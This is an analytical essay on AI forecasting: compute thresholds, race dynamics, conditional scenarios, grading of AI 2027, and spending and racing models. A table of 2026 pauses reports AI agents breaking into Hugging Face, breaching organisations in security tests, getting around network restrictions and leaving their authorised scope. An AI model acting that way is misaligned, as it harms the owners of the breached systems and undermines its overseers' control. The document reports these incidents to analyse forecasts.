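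A self-fulfilling race also needs China to take part, and the signs of that were weak when Transformer published its 2026 article, which draws on a forthcoming paper by critics of the race story. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and the government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would need. Several Chinese AI companies do say they want to build AGI, according to the article. Washington had been talking about a race for nine years, but Beijing hadn't clearly joined one. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, according to Axios.

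Forecasts may also influence the AI models trained on them. Some critics fear that a model whose training data includes stories of AI takeover will learn to behave like the AI in the stories. Kokotajlo thinks developers should remove such stories from the data, but he says that if a developer's safety depended on this, the developer would be building AI so carelessly that something else would probably go wrong.

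### Compute thresholds

Laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute give developers a reason to stay below it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York have since passed laws that use the same threshold.

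Lawmakers choose a compute threshold based on which future models they expect to be dangerous, and they may move it in response to forecasts of how many models will cross it. For example, a regulator with a small staff might not be able to oversee the 235 models above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030. Developers then respond to the law, whether or not they have seen the forecasts that influenced it.

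The largest developers haven't stayed below the thresholds. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the European threshold and five times the American ones. GPT-5 used less compute than the model before it, but when OpenAI released it in August 2025, the federal threshold no longer existed and California hadn't yet passed its law. Epoch AI's explanation, that OpenAI got more from post-training and was short of time, would account for the decrease without a legal motive.

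The further above a threshold a developer planned to train, the more performance it gives up by staying below it. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, loss falls with training compute C as C^−0.05, so cutting a run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP raises the loss by less than 1%. A small developer might accept that to avoid paperwork. Cutting a run from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ FLOP raises the loss by about 8%, and a company competing for the best model wouldn't accept that just to avoid reporting.

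If developers avoid thresholds, the evidence should appear among medium-sized models. Suppose developers train 20 models using between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 8 using between 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵. The two ranges are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, so a drop that large right at the threshold would suggest avoidance, especially if it appeared only after the law took effect. This test requires accurate compute figures, which many developers don't publish. Developers just above a threshold have the strongest reason to withhold them, so missing data could create a drop even if nobody had changed a training run.

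### Brakes

Leicht argues that fast AI progress slows itself down, and calls it "homeostatic", as a body is when it regulates its own temperature. He describes the following brakes:

- **Organisation.** A company that grows very quickly to serve millions of customers needs managers, lawyers and support staff, and may lose the culture that produced its discoveries.
- **Compute.** The number of chips available in a given year depends on decisions made years before. If AI becomes much more useful, developers need more of those chips to serve customers and have fewer left for research.
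- **Backlash.** Sudden change provokes more resistance than gradual change. The rapid automation of weaving led to violent uprisings, while the slower automation of farming gave workers time to move to other jobs.

The easiest argument to check is that serving customers will leave a smaller share of compute for training and research. In Leicht's example, an AI agent that can work for twice as long, and that people use twice as much, needs four times the compute. He puts efficiency gains at about 3× a year, so if the change takes a year, the net increase is only about a third. Dean projects that a leading developer's compute will grow about 3.4× a year. Serving customers would therefore take a growing share only if usage, measured in compute before efficiency gains, grew more than tenfold a year. Leicht expects customers to insist on the best and most expensive models, which would weaken the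 effect of efficiency gains. Anthropic still put at least two thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 into training, research and internal use.

The AI Futures Project accepts that the effects Leicht describes are real, but expects them to come too late to matter. In *AI 2027*, most of the acceleration happens inside one company in about a year, before the public has seen the models involved. The forecasters think private demonstrations would keep investors paying during that year, and they point out that Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up, reached a valuation of $30 billion without having made a product. Leicht anticipates this argument, saying that the investment required will soon be a sizeable part of large countries' output, and that nobody will commit so much without seeing the technology work in the real economy. They disagree mainly about how long the acceleration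 would take. If it took five years instead of one, demonstrations alone would probably not be enough to keep investors paying.

Leicht's brakes don't depend on anyone reading a forecast, because people would be reacting to AI itself, but warnings can make a brake happen earlier. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of climate change, where scientists' warnings led governments to invest in green technology, which made the worst outcomes less likely. Scientists then face a dilemma, because a forecast that allowed for this response would sound less alarming and might weaken the response. The suggested remedy, as in the Covid-19 example, is to make separate forecasts with and without a response.

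Several AI developers slowed some of their work in 2026, and incidents explain most of it:

| Date | Action | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on GPT-6 Astra that lacks stronger controls | It can't rule out that the model will reach its "critical" capability level |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
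| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during security tests |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and other work with tools for its most capable models | An agent had got around network restrictions during a training run |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |

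Reuters reported the pause of 7 August and the shelved release, Axios reported the August pause in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India attributes the late September pause to the agent in the table, while the Associated Press links it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, the pause was a response to something that had already happened.

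OpenAI's pause of 7 August is the exception, because the company acted on an estimate of what an unfinished model might be able to do. But OpenAI made that estimate itself, using access to the model that no outside forecaster had.

Forecasts played a larger part in the calls for a general slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He was worried about where this would lead, but he was also writing after a summer of incidents, and readers can't tell how much each influenced him. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and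 Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

The direct effect on compute has been small. At the trend growth rate of 5× a year, a two-week delay makes the largest run on a given date about 6% smaller. Outside evaluators don't reduce compute unless they find something that leads a company to stop a run. A lasting agreement on pace would have a much larger effect. By early October the companies had endorsed the idea but had not said how much slower they would go.

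### Published forecasts beside private ones

Kokotajlo's defence of *AI 2027* suggests that published forecasts may have little effect on developers, because developers already expect much of what the forecasts describe. He calls it an open secret that many people at AI companies expect something like his scenario and are too busy building it to write it down. He describes his earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as mostly a statement of what experts already thought.

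Wachter and Wachter try to infer what companies believe from what they spend. In their model, a boom is a sudden jump in the productivity of AI, and a company buys capital until the last dollar is expected to earn just enough to cover its cost. The desired stock of capital is then proportional to

current productivity × Ω^(1/(1−α)), where Ω = 1 − p + p × B^(1−α)

Here p is the probability of another boom in the next period, B is the factor by which it would raise productivity, and α is capital's share of income. Wachter and Wachter calculate that a boom would have to raise productivity by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending they project for 2027. That boom alone would add about 5 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030. In their scenarios with further booms of the same size, the added growth is as much as 58 points.

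The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a persuasive forecast could raise investment. Suppose α is one third and B is 2.7. If a published forecast convinces a company's board that the probability of another boom is 50% instead of 40%, the company wants about 10% more capital. That could raise a single year's budget by more than 10%, because the company's capital also includes what it bought in earlier years. Even so, the rise would be much smaller than the near-doubling that the five companies planned for 2026, which suggests that published forecasts could account for only part of that increase.

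The model can't be used to tell where a board's 40% or 50% came from, because the spending would be the same whether the source was internal tests, customers' orders, *AI 2027* or a rival's announcement. The model also assumes that companies invest only where they expect to break even. A company that feared falling behind might invest at a loss, and the 2.7× would then overstate how productive its managers expect AI to be.

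Published forecasts also disagree widely, so companies can choose among them. Wachter and Wachter cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. The five companies have more than tripled their planned spending since then. A manager who wanted to justify spending more could have cited Aschenbrenner instead. If managers choose a forecast after setting the budget, the citation is not evidence that the forecast influenced them.

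## Stating what a scenario assumes, and scoring it afterwards

Published forecasts of AI progress disagree partly because the forecasters are answering different questions. Some assume that nobody slows down, some assume that developers will spend what they have announced, and some try to guess what governments will do. Their dates can differ by years even if they agree about the technology. Readers can't compare the dates, or judge later who was right, unless they know which decisions each forecaster held fixed.

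### Sorting the drivers for one user

A forecaster can start by naming one user and one period, and then mark each driver as:

- fixed for the period
- uncertain and outside anyone's control, such as how much efficiency a given amount of research will yield
- chosen by developers
- chosen by governments

The same driver can belong in different groups for different users. Three hypothetical users are a planner of power stations that will open in 2030, an official drafting a rule on large training runs that takes effect next year, and a manager of next year's compute at a leading developer.

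| Driver | Power planner, to 2030 | Official, next year | Compute manager, next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres with a power connection | Chosen by developers | Fixed | Fixed |
| Share of compute that the largest run gets | Hardly matters | Chosen by developers | The manager's own choice |
| Competitors' spending | Chosen by developers | Chosen by developers | Chosen by developers |
| Rules on large training runs | Chosen by governments | The official's own choice | Chosen by governments |
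| Efficiency gained per unit of research | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

A scenario should give one number for a fixed driver, a range or probability for an uncertain one, and a separate forecast for each option when the user controls the driver. For example, an official choosing a reporting threshold needs to know how many developers would have to report at each threshold she is considering. A forecast that she has a 40% chance of adopting the rule would not help her choose.

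Other people's choices are the hardest to handle, because they can react to both the user's decision and the forecast. For example, Epoch AI's median estimate of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 helps an official only if developers would train the same models under her rule.

Chip makers and power companies don't fit neatly into the four groups. But over periods longer than a year they respond mainly to orders, so a forecaster can usually treat their decisions as part of the developers' decisions.

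### Five assumptions about other people's choices

Suppose that developers' compute has grown 4× a year, their announced budgets imply 2.5×, suppliers could support 5×, and a proposed treaty would limit growth to 1.5×. Over two years, compute would grow 16-fold on the past trend, about 6-fold on the announced budgets, 25-fold at the suppliers' limit and a little over 2-fold under the treaty. Four forecasters who agree on all these facts could still publish four different numbers, because each assumes a different growth rate.

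The treaty case is a policy path, which describes what happens if governments carry out a particular policy. The most detailed one for AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters call it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though they think it plausible enough to aim for.

| Assumption | What the forecaster holds fixed | Example | Main weakness |
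|---|---|---|---|
| No response | Past growth continues whatever happens | Cotra's spending path | People do react |
| Stated plans | Developers do what they have announced | Whitfill and colleagues' use of OpenAI's budget | Developers revise plans within months |
| As fast as is technically feasible | Nobody slows down on purpose | AI Futures Project since August 2026 | Readers must estimate the chance of a slowdown themselves |
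| Policy path | Governments carry out a described policy | *AI 2040* | Governments may never adopt it |
| Response included | How people react, including to the forecast | None of the five main models | Nobody has measured the reaction |

Under the last assumption, the forecaster would look for a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that still holds after developers react to it. Scenarios that make the other assumptions leave out this reaction, so they are easier to produce but answer a narrower question.

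### How climate scientists and central banks do it

Climate scientists have long dealt with outcomes that depend on policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses five Shared Socio-economic Pathways, which describe how population, economies and technology might develop this century. Modellers first run each pathway without new climate policy, then add policies strict enough to keep warming below a chosen level. Both runs share the same background assumptions, so the difference between them is an estimate of what the policies achieve and cost.

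None of the original models could reach one of the strictest targets under the pathway of rivalry between regions, because countries in that world cooperate too little. An AI scenario that combines an intense race between governments with a strict treaty would need a similar check that the two are compatible.

Readers can still mistake the reference case for a prediction. Many researchers and journalists described an older high-emissions pathway, RCP8.5, as "business as usual". The climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in 2020 that it had become increasingly implausible, partly because it assumed a large expansion of coal. Readers could misread a forecast that assumes no slowdown in AI progress in the same way.

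Central banks offer a closer comparison in one respect, because they forecast inflation and also set the interest rate that affects it. They have used three assumptions about that rate:

- **Constant rate.** The bank forecasts inflation as if it will leave the rate alone. Suppose its target is 2% and it forecasts 4% on this assumption. It then raises the rate, and inflation turns out to be 2.2%. The forecast wasn't wrong, because its condition didn't hold.
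- **Market path.** The bank uses the rates that investors expect. The European Central Bank switched to this from a constant rate in 2006. The assumption is more realistic, but investors are guessing what the bank will do, partly from its forecasts.
- **Own path.** The bank publishes the rates it expects to set. New Zealand's central bank began doing this in 1997 and Norway's in 2005. The forecast then includes the bank's own response.

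An outside forecaster of AI can copy the first two methods by extending the trend or by using what investors expect developers to spend. The third works because a central bank knows its own intentions. A developer could similarly publish a planned path for its training compute. The closest thing available is OpenAI's spending plan, which changed several times in 2026 and doesn't include a figure for training.

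### As fast as is technically feasible

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project didn't say clearly whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters say they "hadn't thought much about this", and some had been assuming the opposite. They then decided to make all their forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, because they think this is more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

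There is a good case for leaving government action out of the forecast. The group's model covers only compute, staff and research, so it can't help predict an act of Congress. An official deciding whether to slow AI down also wants to know what would happen if nobody did. If the forecasters had included a 30% chance of government action, she would have to remove its effect before using the forecast.

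Readers who want a plain probability pay for this. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance that an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a developer's whole coding staff, arrives by January 2030. That figure assumes no slowdown. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown and that an Automated Coder would then have only a 20% chance of arriving by that date. The plain probability is:

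0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

If the reader puts the chance of a slowdown at 60%, the answer falls to 36%. This missing probability matters about as much as many of the technical disagreements. The readers most likely to need it, such as people planning careers or savings, are not in a good position to estimate it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked for a matching series of forecasts on governance and policy, calling it "half the battle".

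Readers can also mistake a change in a forecast's conditions for a change in the forecaster's views. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gave median dates for an Automated Coder of mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. The August dates were slightly earlier. A forecaster who had allowed for a slowdown in April would have moved his date earlier in August simply by no longer allowing for one, even without any news about AI, so readers can't attribute the whole difference to new evidence.

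Stating the condition makes other disagreements easier to interpret. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance a little under 50%, and says separately that agreements to pace or pause development would lengthen the timelines. They may disagree about AI itself, but their forecasts don't seem to differ because of unstated assumptions about politics.

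The November condition is looser than the August one. If one company paused for two weeks, progress would be slower than was technically feasible, but few people would call that a substantial slowdown.

### Conditional questions and combinations of assumptions

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions. They also divide policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Governments should build the expertise to evaluate AI systems whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it arrives slowly.

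For policies that do depend on timing, they recommend triggers for reassessment. If AI systems automate more than half of AI research, for example, planners should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. They advise against triggers that automatically lead to action, because the right threshold is hard to specify in advance. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached the top of benchmarks designed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically in response to any one of these.

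A trigger works best when it depends on a quantity that nobody involved can adjust. If developers report how much of their research AI does, and know that officials will reconsider the rules at 50%, they have a reason to define "research" so that the figure comes out at 45%. The regulator whose threshold made accurate forecasts impossible had the same problem.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published the most explicit account of how to turn such questions into scenarios. Its team worked from August 2024 to April 2025, with feedback from 20 outside experts, and left out people employed in the industry:

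1. The team listed 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI.
2. It kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped some because they act through the others, such as a public backlash, which mainly makes an international agreement more likely.
3. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. One asks whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced models.
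4. It took all the possible combinations, of which there are 2⁹ = 512, and discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers.
5. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each, and it lists baseline assumptions before each scenario. For "Plateau", in which progress stalls, the list includes that high-quality data runs out, that AI agents struggle with long tasks and that private funding dries up. The first two are facts about the technology that nobody controls, while the third is a choice by investors, who might choose differently if they read another forecast. A forecaster could improve the list by marking which assumptions depend on people's choices.

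The centre didn't assign probabilities because it wanted policymakers to consider each future and the decisions that lead to it. Without probabilities, nobody can score the set as a whole, because a scenario that doesn't happen is not an error if its writers never said how likely it was.

Step 4 includes some assumptions about how people respond. The team ruled out any case in which the US and China race to build advanced AI before AI can automate research, because it assumed governments wouldn't give AI such priority without the rapid gains from automation. This rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It also excludes the race that critics of *AI 2027* fear, which starts because both governments believe a forecast. The rule may be right, but readers of the finished scenarios wouldn't know that the team had considered and dropped those cases.

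Scenarios can also give a driver too narrow a range. The team assumed that the largest training run would initially grow by 2.5× a year in Plateau and by up to 3.5× in the fastest scenario. It started from 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, which it counted as a 2024 run. At 2.5×, the largest run of 2025 would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the largest known, Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶. Unless someone trained a much bigger model in secret, growth that year was slower than in any of the five scenarios, including Plateau. The team did allow for growth to slow in later years, for example in an ending where companies turn to commercial products and have less need for very large training runs, but none of its starting rates allowed for a year in which the largest run hardly grew.

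### A scenario table for slower compute

A scenario can also go wrong if it changes one driver but not the others. Suppose compute for training and for research both grow 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, so effective compute grows 12× a year. Then compute growth falls to 2× a year.

| Case | Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Effective compute after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
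| Reference | 4× | 3× | 144× |
| Slower compute, efficiency left unchanged | 2× | 3× | 36× |
| Slower compute, first two years after the change | 2× | Falls from 3× to about 2× | 19–23× |
| Slower compute, once efficiency has adjusted | 2× | 1.73× | 12× |

The last two rows use the law of motion from the discussion of algorithmic progress. The range of 19× to 23× comes from setting λ, the exponent for how much progress speeds up when more research happens at once, to 1 or 0.5. A forecaster who halved compute growth but left out research would publish 36×, which is 1.6 to 1.9 times too high in the first two years and three times too high in the long run.

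Whether the 36× row is a mistake depends on what causes the slowdown. If chips are scarce, developers have less compute for both experiments and training, so efficiency grows more slowly too. But if an agreement limits only the size of the largest training run, developers can keep buying chips at the old rate and use them for experiments. Research compute then grows at least 4× a year, efficiency keeps growing at about 3×, and 36× is roughly right. It could even be too low, since developers would have more compute left over for research, unless the new methods save less compute in smaller runs.

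Each scenario needs a sentence stating which compute slows, for whom and why. "Compute grows 2× a year" could result from a war that cuts off chip supplies, an investment crash or a treaty, and developers would respond differently to each. If investors withdrew their money, for example, developers would also have to cut staff, which a chip shortage wouldn't force them to do.

### When a conditional forecast can be graded

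A forecast of what will happen if no developer slows down can be graded only if none does. The forecaster can score the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) when the condition holds, and record no score when it doesn't. This works like a called-off bet, in which both sides get their stakes back if the condition fails.

This gives forecasters an incentive to choose conditions that never hold. Taken literally, the condition "as fast as is technically feasible" had already failed by the end of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training and OpenAI had shelved a model. On that reading, nobody could ever score the AI Futures Project's August forecasts. The looser November condition probably still held in early December. At that point, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest frontier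 model and Amodei had written a second essay calling for legislation on the pace of development.

To avoid arguments later, a forecaster can publish each condition with a test of whether it was met. For example, a slowdown could count as substantial if a leading developer stops its largest training run for more than three months, or if a law limits training compute. The test should use something outsiders can observe, which is difficult when developers don't disclose the size of their runs. OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its base models predict text. This could help show whether an agreed pace is being kept, but only OpenAI can take that measurement.

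Even with a clear test, the cases in which nobody slows down may not be typical. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. If nobody slows down, an Automated Coder has a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 when research is easy and a 30% chance when it is hard. A forecaster who asks what would happen if nobody slowed down averages the two and gives 60%.

But governments are more likely to act when progress is alarming. Suppose they impose a slowdown 60% of the time if research is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. Nobody slows down in 20% of all cases with easy research and 45% with hard research. Among those cases, an Automated Coder arrives

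(0.20 × 90% + 0.45 × 30%) ÷ 0.65 = 48%

of the time. The forecast of 60% was a correct statement about the technology, yet it will look 12 points too high if people check it only when no slowdown happens. The word "conditional" covers both questions, so a forecaster should specify whether the number means "if we prevented any slowdown" or "if we later observe that there wasn't one".

When a scenario's assumption fails, graders can still test the forecaster's model. Suppose she predicted 144-fold growth in effective compute over two years, assuming compute would grow 4× a year, but compute actually grew 2× a year. Graders can put the actual compute into her model, which should then give 19× to 23×, and compare that with an estimate of what happened. If the two agree, she modelled the technology well but misjudged what developers would do. Cotra's forecast had the opposite problem, because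 her spending path was close but her rate of algorithmic progress was far too low.

According to *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), Nathan Delisle checked the calculations in Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" driver by driver after a year. The scorecard grades eight major predictions from the essay and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. The scorecard also lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for a grader to protect an earlier opinion.

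### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it gives dates and numbers, and its two endings diverge only in late 2027, so graders can score the earlier years without choosing between them. The writers aimed for "predictive accuracy" and described a single path, choosing 2027 because it was their most likely year for AGI. Their median dates were somewhat later, so they would have expected the world to lag behind the scenario.

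The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are going half as fast. For instance, the leading company in the scenario reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after about six months, so the pace on that item was roughly a third.

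| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Gap between the top US developers | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Largest training run | Grows well beyond GPT-4.5's | Probably no substantially larger run |

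The team put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging all 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern compute. The team chose category averages because it considers compute less central to its uncertainty than what a given amount of compute can achieve. That is reasonable for grading a forecast of abilities, but giving compute more weight would be better for testing a compute projection. On compute, progress mostly matched the scenario's pace, except for the largest run.

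Some scores depend on the forecasters' own revisions. The scenario includes a figure for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research, and progress on uplift scored 17%. One of the graders explained in a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that the score was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start, not because uplift had grown slowly. Suppose they had believed that uplift was 1.2× in April 2025 and would reach 1.5×, but now think that it started at 1.1× and has reached 1.25×. Uplift would have made a sixth of the predicted gain if measured from the original starting point, but half if measured from the revised one.

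An error in the original graph also affected a score. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team published. The first figure is a better test of the model, and the second is a better test of the forecast readers saw.

The team turns a pace into a new date by stretching the time since April 2025, or 2025.25:

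new date = 2025.25 + (date in the scenario − 2025.25) ÷ pace

If progress continues at a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario's rapid takeoff, which spans 2027, would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the team expects growth in training compute and staff to slow, and adjusting for that with its model gives mid-2028 to mid-2030. Using even a simple grade to forecast therefore requires an assumption about developers' future budgets.

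By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may have come about because it had stopped counting old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3× to 3×, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR is right, the AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, AI's contribution to research had been among the predictions furthest behind schedule.

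Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI's staff use AI to reach a very different conclusion. He finds that the length of real tasks that AI completed there with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in *AI 2027*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, while work inside a company is messier. Both findings could be true, because developers may get a large speedup by giving AI many short tasks. But they lead to opposite grades for the scenario. Its readers care about the measure that predicts when AI can do research without people, and nobody yet knows which one that is.

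The scenario's clearest miss by August was its forecast of a government decision. In a section called "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and makes acquiring compute a high priority. The AI Futures Project concluded that this hadn't happened. It thinks the scenario's estimate that China has 12% of the world's compute was still reasonable, and that Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American ones, close to the scenario's six. The forecasters were right about China's position and wrong about its government's actions, as a pure technology forecaster should expect. One case isn't enough to tell whether government decisions are generally harder to forecast than chips, and forecasters will need to grade the two separately to find out.

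## Modelling the developers' decisions

A forecaster who lets developers' choices vary needs a model of how they choose. A spending rule suits budgets, which developers revise as revenue and competition change. A game-theoretic model suits choices that depend on guessing a rival's move, such as how much safety testing to skip in order to release first. Role-play, in which people act as the developers, can reveal moves that the other two methods leave out.

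### A spending rule that includes the forecast

The planner in *GATE* has no rivals and learns nothing from forecasts. A rule for a single developer can include both. In this invented version, the developer first estimates what its strongest rival will spend:

expected rival spending = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × published forecast

It then sets its own budget:

spending = r × expected revenue + m × (expected rival spending − r × expected revenue)

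Here w is how much managers trust the forecast, r is the share of revenue they would spend on compute if they had no rival, and m is how much of the gap to the rival they try to close. The second part of the budget applies only if they expect the rival to spend more than r × expected revenue. Total spending can't exceed L, the most compute the developer can pay for and get delivered.

Suppose the developer expects revenue of $40 billion and r is 0.5, so it would spend $20 billion without a rival. Its own estimate of the rival's spending is $30 billion, the published forecast is $40 billion, w is 0.2 and m is 0.5. It then expects the rival to spend $32 billion and sets its own budget at $26 billion. Without the forecast, it would have spent $25 billion. Each extra dollar in the forecast adds m × w, or 10 cents. Changing one term at a time gives the branches of a scenario:

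| What changes | Spending with no forecast | Spending after a forecast of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25 billion | $26 billion |
| Managers trust the forecast more (w = 0.6) | $25 billion | $28 billion |
| Rival cuts its plan to $20 billion | $20 billion | $22 billion |
| Expected revenue doubles | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Only $24 billion of compute is available | $24 billion | $24 billion |

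The third row matters most for anyone trying to arrange a slowdown, because the rival has announced a cut but an out-of-date forecast keeps this developer's budget $2 billion higher than it would otherwise be. In the last two rows the forecast has no effect this year, although it might lead a developer short of chips to order chips for later years sooner.

Rivals also react to each other. Suppose two identical developers use the starting values, and each learns the other's real budget before setting its own. Without a forecast, both would spend $20 billion. If an analyst forecasts that each will spend $40 billion, they settle at about $23.3 billion. The forecast raises spending by a sixth, even though it is too high by almost $17 billion.

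Some of the terms are easier to estimate than others:

- **r** can come from company filings and press reports, although developers that spend borrowed money ahead of revenue may have an r above 1.
- **Expected revenue** can come from projected capabilities. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown 10× a year for several years, but expects this to slow and uses a median of 5–7× for current growth.
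- **L** depends on chip supply and on how much the developer can take from the half or more of the world's AI compute that, according to Epoch AI, the leading developers probably don't use.
- **m** is observable only when a rival's spending changes for reasons that don't affect the whole market, for example because one supplier fails to deliver.
- **w** is unknown. Researchers could show different forecasts to randomly chosen managers and ask each to set a budget, but an imaginary budget costs nothing.

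A modeller could then connect the rule to a capabilities model. The AI Futures Project estimates that revenue rises 10-fold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a developer whose yearly gain fell from 15 points to 10 would see revenue grow 4.6× instead of 10×. Under the rule, the developer would then have a smaller budget and buy less compute, which would slow the next year's gain. The link between capability and revenue may not hold, because it leaves out how much compute a developer uses to serve customers and what margin it earns.

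The rule predicts that changes in the forecast have no effect on budgets as long as expected rival spending, with the forecast already included, stays below r × expected revenue. If developers in that position still raised their budgets whenever the forecast went up, the rule would be wrong, and they would be using the forecast for something other than judging a rival, perhaps to estimate demand. Fitting the rule to past budgets would be a much weaker test, because with few large developers and a few years of data, a rule with three or four adjustable terms would fit almost any history. A modeller should set the terms using data up to one year and publish predictions for the next.

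### Racing and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model developers who can go faster by taking less care:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI.
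4. That AI is safe with probability s. If it isn't safe, every team gets 0.
5. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

In equilibrium, no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The winner's safety then depends on what the teams know, and is never more than 1:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | μ ÷ (n × e) |
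| Only its own capability | c ÷ (n × e − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Gap between the top two teams ÷ e |

The last formula is the easiest to derive. If the second team accepts defeat, it gets s × (1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, it must cut its safety to just below s minus the gap. Overtaking is better for it if s − gap is more than s × (1 − e), or equivalently if s is more than gap ÷ e. The leader therefore chooses gap ÷ e, the highest level of safety at which the second team has no reason to overtake.

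With two teams and e at 0.5, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (μ = 0.5) | Skill matters a lot (μ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 78% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 16% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. In both columns the teams are safest when they know nothing, but moving from private to public knowledge makes the race safer in the left column and more dangerous in the right.

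These averages also hide a large difference between close and uneven races. When everyone knows everyone's capability and the gap is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.8. When the gap is 0.05, the leader chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. Public information therefore makes a race safer if it reveals a clear leader and more dangerous if it reveals that two teams are almost level. A government agency couldn't avoid the danger by publishing only large gaps, because developers would soon learn that when it published nothing, the race was close.

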